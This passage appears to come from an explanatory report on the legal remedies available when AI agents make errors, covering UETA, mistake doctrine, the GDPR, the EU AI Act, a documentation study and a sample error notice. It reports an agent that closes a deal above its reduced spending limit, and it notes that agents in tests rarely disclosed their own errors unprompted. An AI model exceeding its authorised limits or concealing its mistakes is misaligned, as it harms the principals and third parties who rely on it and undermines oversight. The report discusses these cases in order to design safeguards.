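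The wording does not support this reading well. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* applies the exception to an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The dog-food buyer made no error, and the agent was acting for the buyer. The official comment on UETA also limits the exception to human error. One could argue that a shopping agent belongs to the company that provides it, so a user who words an instruction badly is dealing with another person's agent. But this would not help a user whose agent misread a clear instruction.

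Another part of section 10 offers a better option. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel a contract affected by an error that the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that an agreed spending limit could serve as such a procedure. For example, if a retailer had agreed to reject orders above $100 and then accepted one for $250, the user might be able to cancel it. The official comment gives this some support with an example in which a buyer's own computer system turns an order for 100 items into one for 1,000. But most shoppers have never agreed on a security procedure with a retailer.

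| Who made the error | Does section 10 help the buyer? |
|---|---|
| An individual dealing with the seller's agent, with no chance to correct it | Yes, if the buyer meets the conditions |
| The buyer's own agent, where the seller skipped an agreed check | Possibly |
| The buyer's own agent, with no agreed check | Probably not, although no settled answer exists |

Where section 10 does not help, the general law of mistake applies. According to Stern and Greenwood, one party's mistake can undo a US contract only under certain conditions. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a serious adverse effect, and the mistaken party must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement must be unconscionable. They imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent mentions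 the Texas conference in a note to the hotel, the hotel arguably has reason to know of the mistake. Without such a clue, the traveller's case is weaker. Quoine lost its dispute with B2C2, which shows that even an extreme price may not be enough for a claim of mistake to succeed.

Companies have fewer protections than individuals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to the intended $10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, closes the deal at a price above the new limit. UETA's exception for individuals would not cover the company, and the seller did not know that the limit had changed. In practice, the company would have to use the marketplace's dispute process. The paper suggests that agents should confirm their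 authority just before closing a deal and that marketplaces could add a cooling-off period.

For a consumer purchase, disputing the card charge may be simpler than making any of these arguments. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reports that the bank can often undo the payment.

### People who never dealt with the agent

Suppose the shop's agent tries to recover the £432 but takes it from another customer, Ms Patel, who has not contacted the shop for months. The agent also records that she owes the shop money. She can demand the £432 back because the shop had no right to it. She may also be able to claim for bank charges or other losses, but for these she may have to show that the shop was careless.

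*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that if an operator's liability for harm depends on how much control it has over its agent, it could reduce its liability by supervising the agent less. The paper cites the legal scholar Kolt's proposal to divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A proposed EU directive on AI liability will not settle the matter, because the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

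Data protection law gives Ms Patel a more direct way to correct the record. Under Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay, whether or not they have ever used its agent. Article 19 requires the organisation to send the correction to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the shop had reported the false debt to a credit agency, it would have to send the agency the correction. The UK's version of the GDPR keeps a similar right to correction.

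The shop can probably keep a log entry of its agent's mistake, because the entry is accurate. But it has to make clear in the log that Ms Patel does not owe the money.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. Organisations may make such decisions only when a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. These rights guarantee a review, but the reviewer may still reach the same decision. A mistaken £48 refund would probably not be significant enough to qualify.

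### Overriding an output under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use certain AI systems. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a *high-risk* system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover only some agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the act has no separate category for agents. An agent used on its own is high-risk only if its purpose appears in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

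The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 lets the overseer reverse an output, but it does not give the affected person a right to have the effects undone. If an agent rejects a job applicant and the employer then hires someone else, an employee can change "rejected" to "accepted" in the system, but the job has already been filled. For the reversal to help the applicant, the employer would have to review the rejection before hiring anyone else.

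### How often do agent documents describe a remedy?

A right is of little use to people who cannot find out what the agent did or where to complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see which controls a reader could identify. They used 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks:

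| Control | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or a record of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

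Recovery counted only if it could undo, compensate for or otherwise repair an outside effect, so a simple retry did not qualify. A way to challenge an action counted only if it led to a review or remedy, so a feedback form alone was not enough. The only clear example came from general work on designing AI decisions that people can contest, and it did not describe an actual agent. Yet 30 documents clearly acknowledged that agents could affect third parties.

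The counts do not show how many deployed agents lack these controls. Researchers writing about an agent's abilities have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and a company may describe its procedure in its customer terms. The 17 other sources showed a similar pattern, but they are a small group. None clearly described recovery, and one clearly described a way to challenge an action. One researcher did the main coding, and the study does not report how closely a second person's coding would have matched. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in detail, so the sample is not representative.

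The results suggest that a deployer cannot rely on its vendor's documents for a complaints procedure. It will probably have to write its own and connect it to its logs, so that an employee can trace a complaint to the action it concerns.

### What to put in a notice of an error

Affected people often learn of a faulty action only from its consequences, so the deployer should contact them first. Shi and DiFranzo recommend telling them what action involved them, what authority was behind it, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. Affected people don't need the agent's full log, which may contain other people's data. The notice should give the action an identifier so that the recipient can refer to it without reconstructing what happened.

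Under the GDPR, if an error destroys, changes or discloses personal data and is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation usually has to tell them without undue delay. The notice must at least describe the breach in plain language, name a contact, and explain the likely consequences and what the organisation has done about them. The same information is sensible in notices about less serious errors.

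A notice to Ms Patel might contain the following:

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | "On 4 March our automated refund system took £432 from your account by mistake. You did not owe us this money." |
| Reference | "Case 7731-B" |
| Why it happened | "We had told the system to recover an overpayment from another customer." |
| What the shop has corrected | "We returned the £432 on 5 March and removed the debt from your record." |
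| What may remain | "Your bank may have charged you an overdraft fee. We also reported the debt to a credit agency, which we have asked to delete it." |
| What she can do | "Send us any bank charges and we will repay them. You can also dispute the payment with your bank, which may set a deadline." |
| Who will review a complaint | "Our payments manager will review your case and reply within five working days." |

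Ms Patel needs the row on what may remain so that she can look for a fee or a wrong credit entry that the shop cannot see. The shop may leave this row out because it considers the matter closed once it has returned the money. If the shop doesn't yet know the full extent of the error, it should send the facts it has and follow up later, since a delay could leave her too little time to dispute the payment.

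An employee or ordinary software should send the notice, because in tests most agents rarely disclosed their own errors without being told to. It should go to an address the person uses, unlike many of Michigan's fraud notices. The shop should keep the relevant log entries until the deadline for complaints has passed, and for longer if Ms Patel disputes its account.
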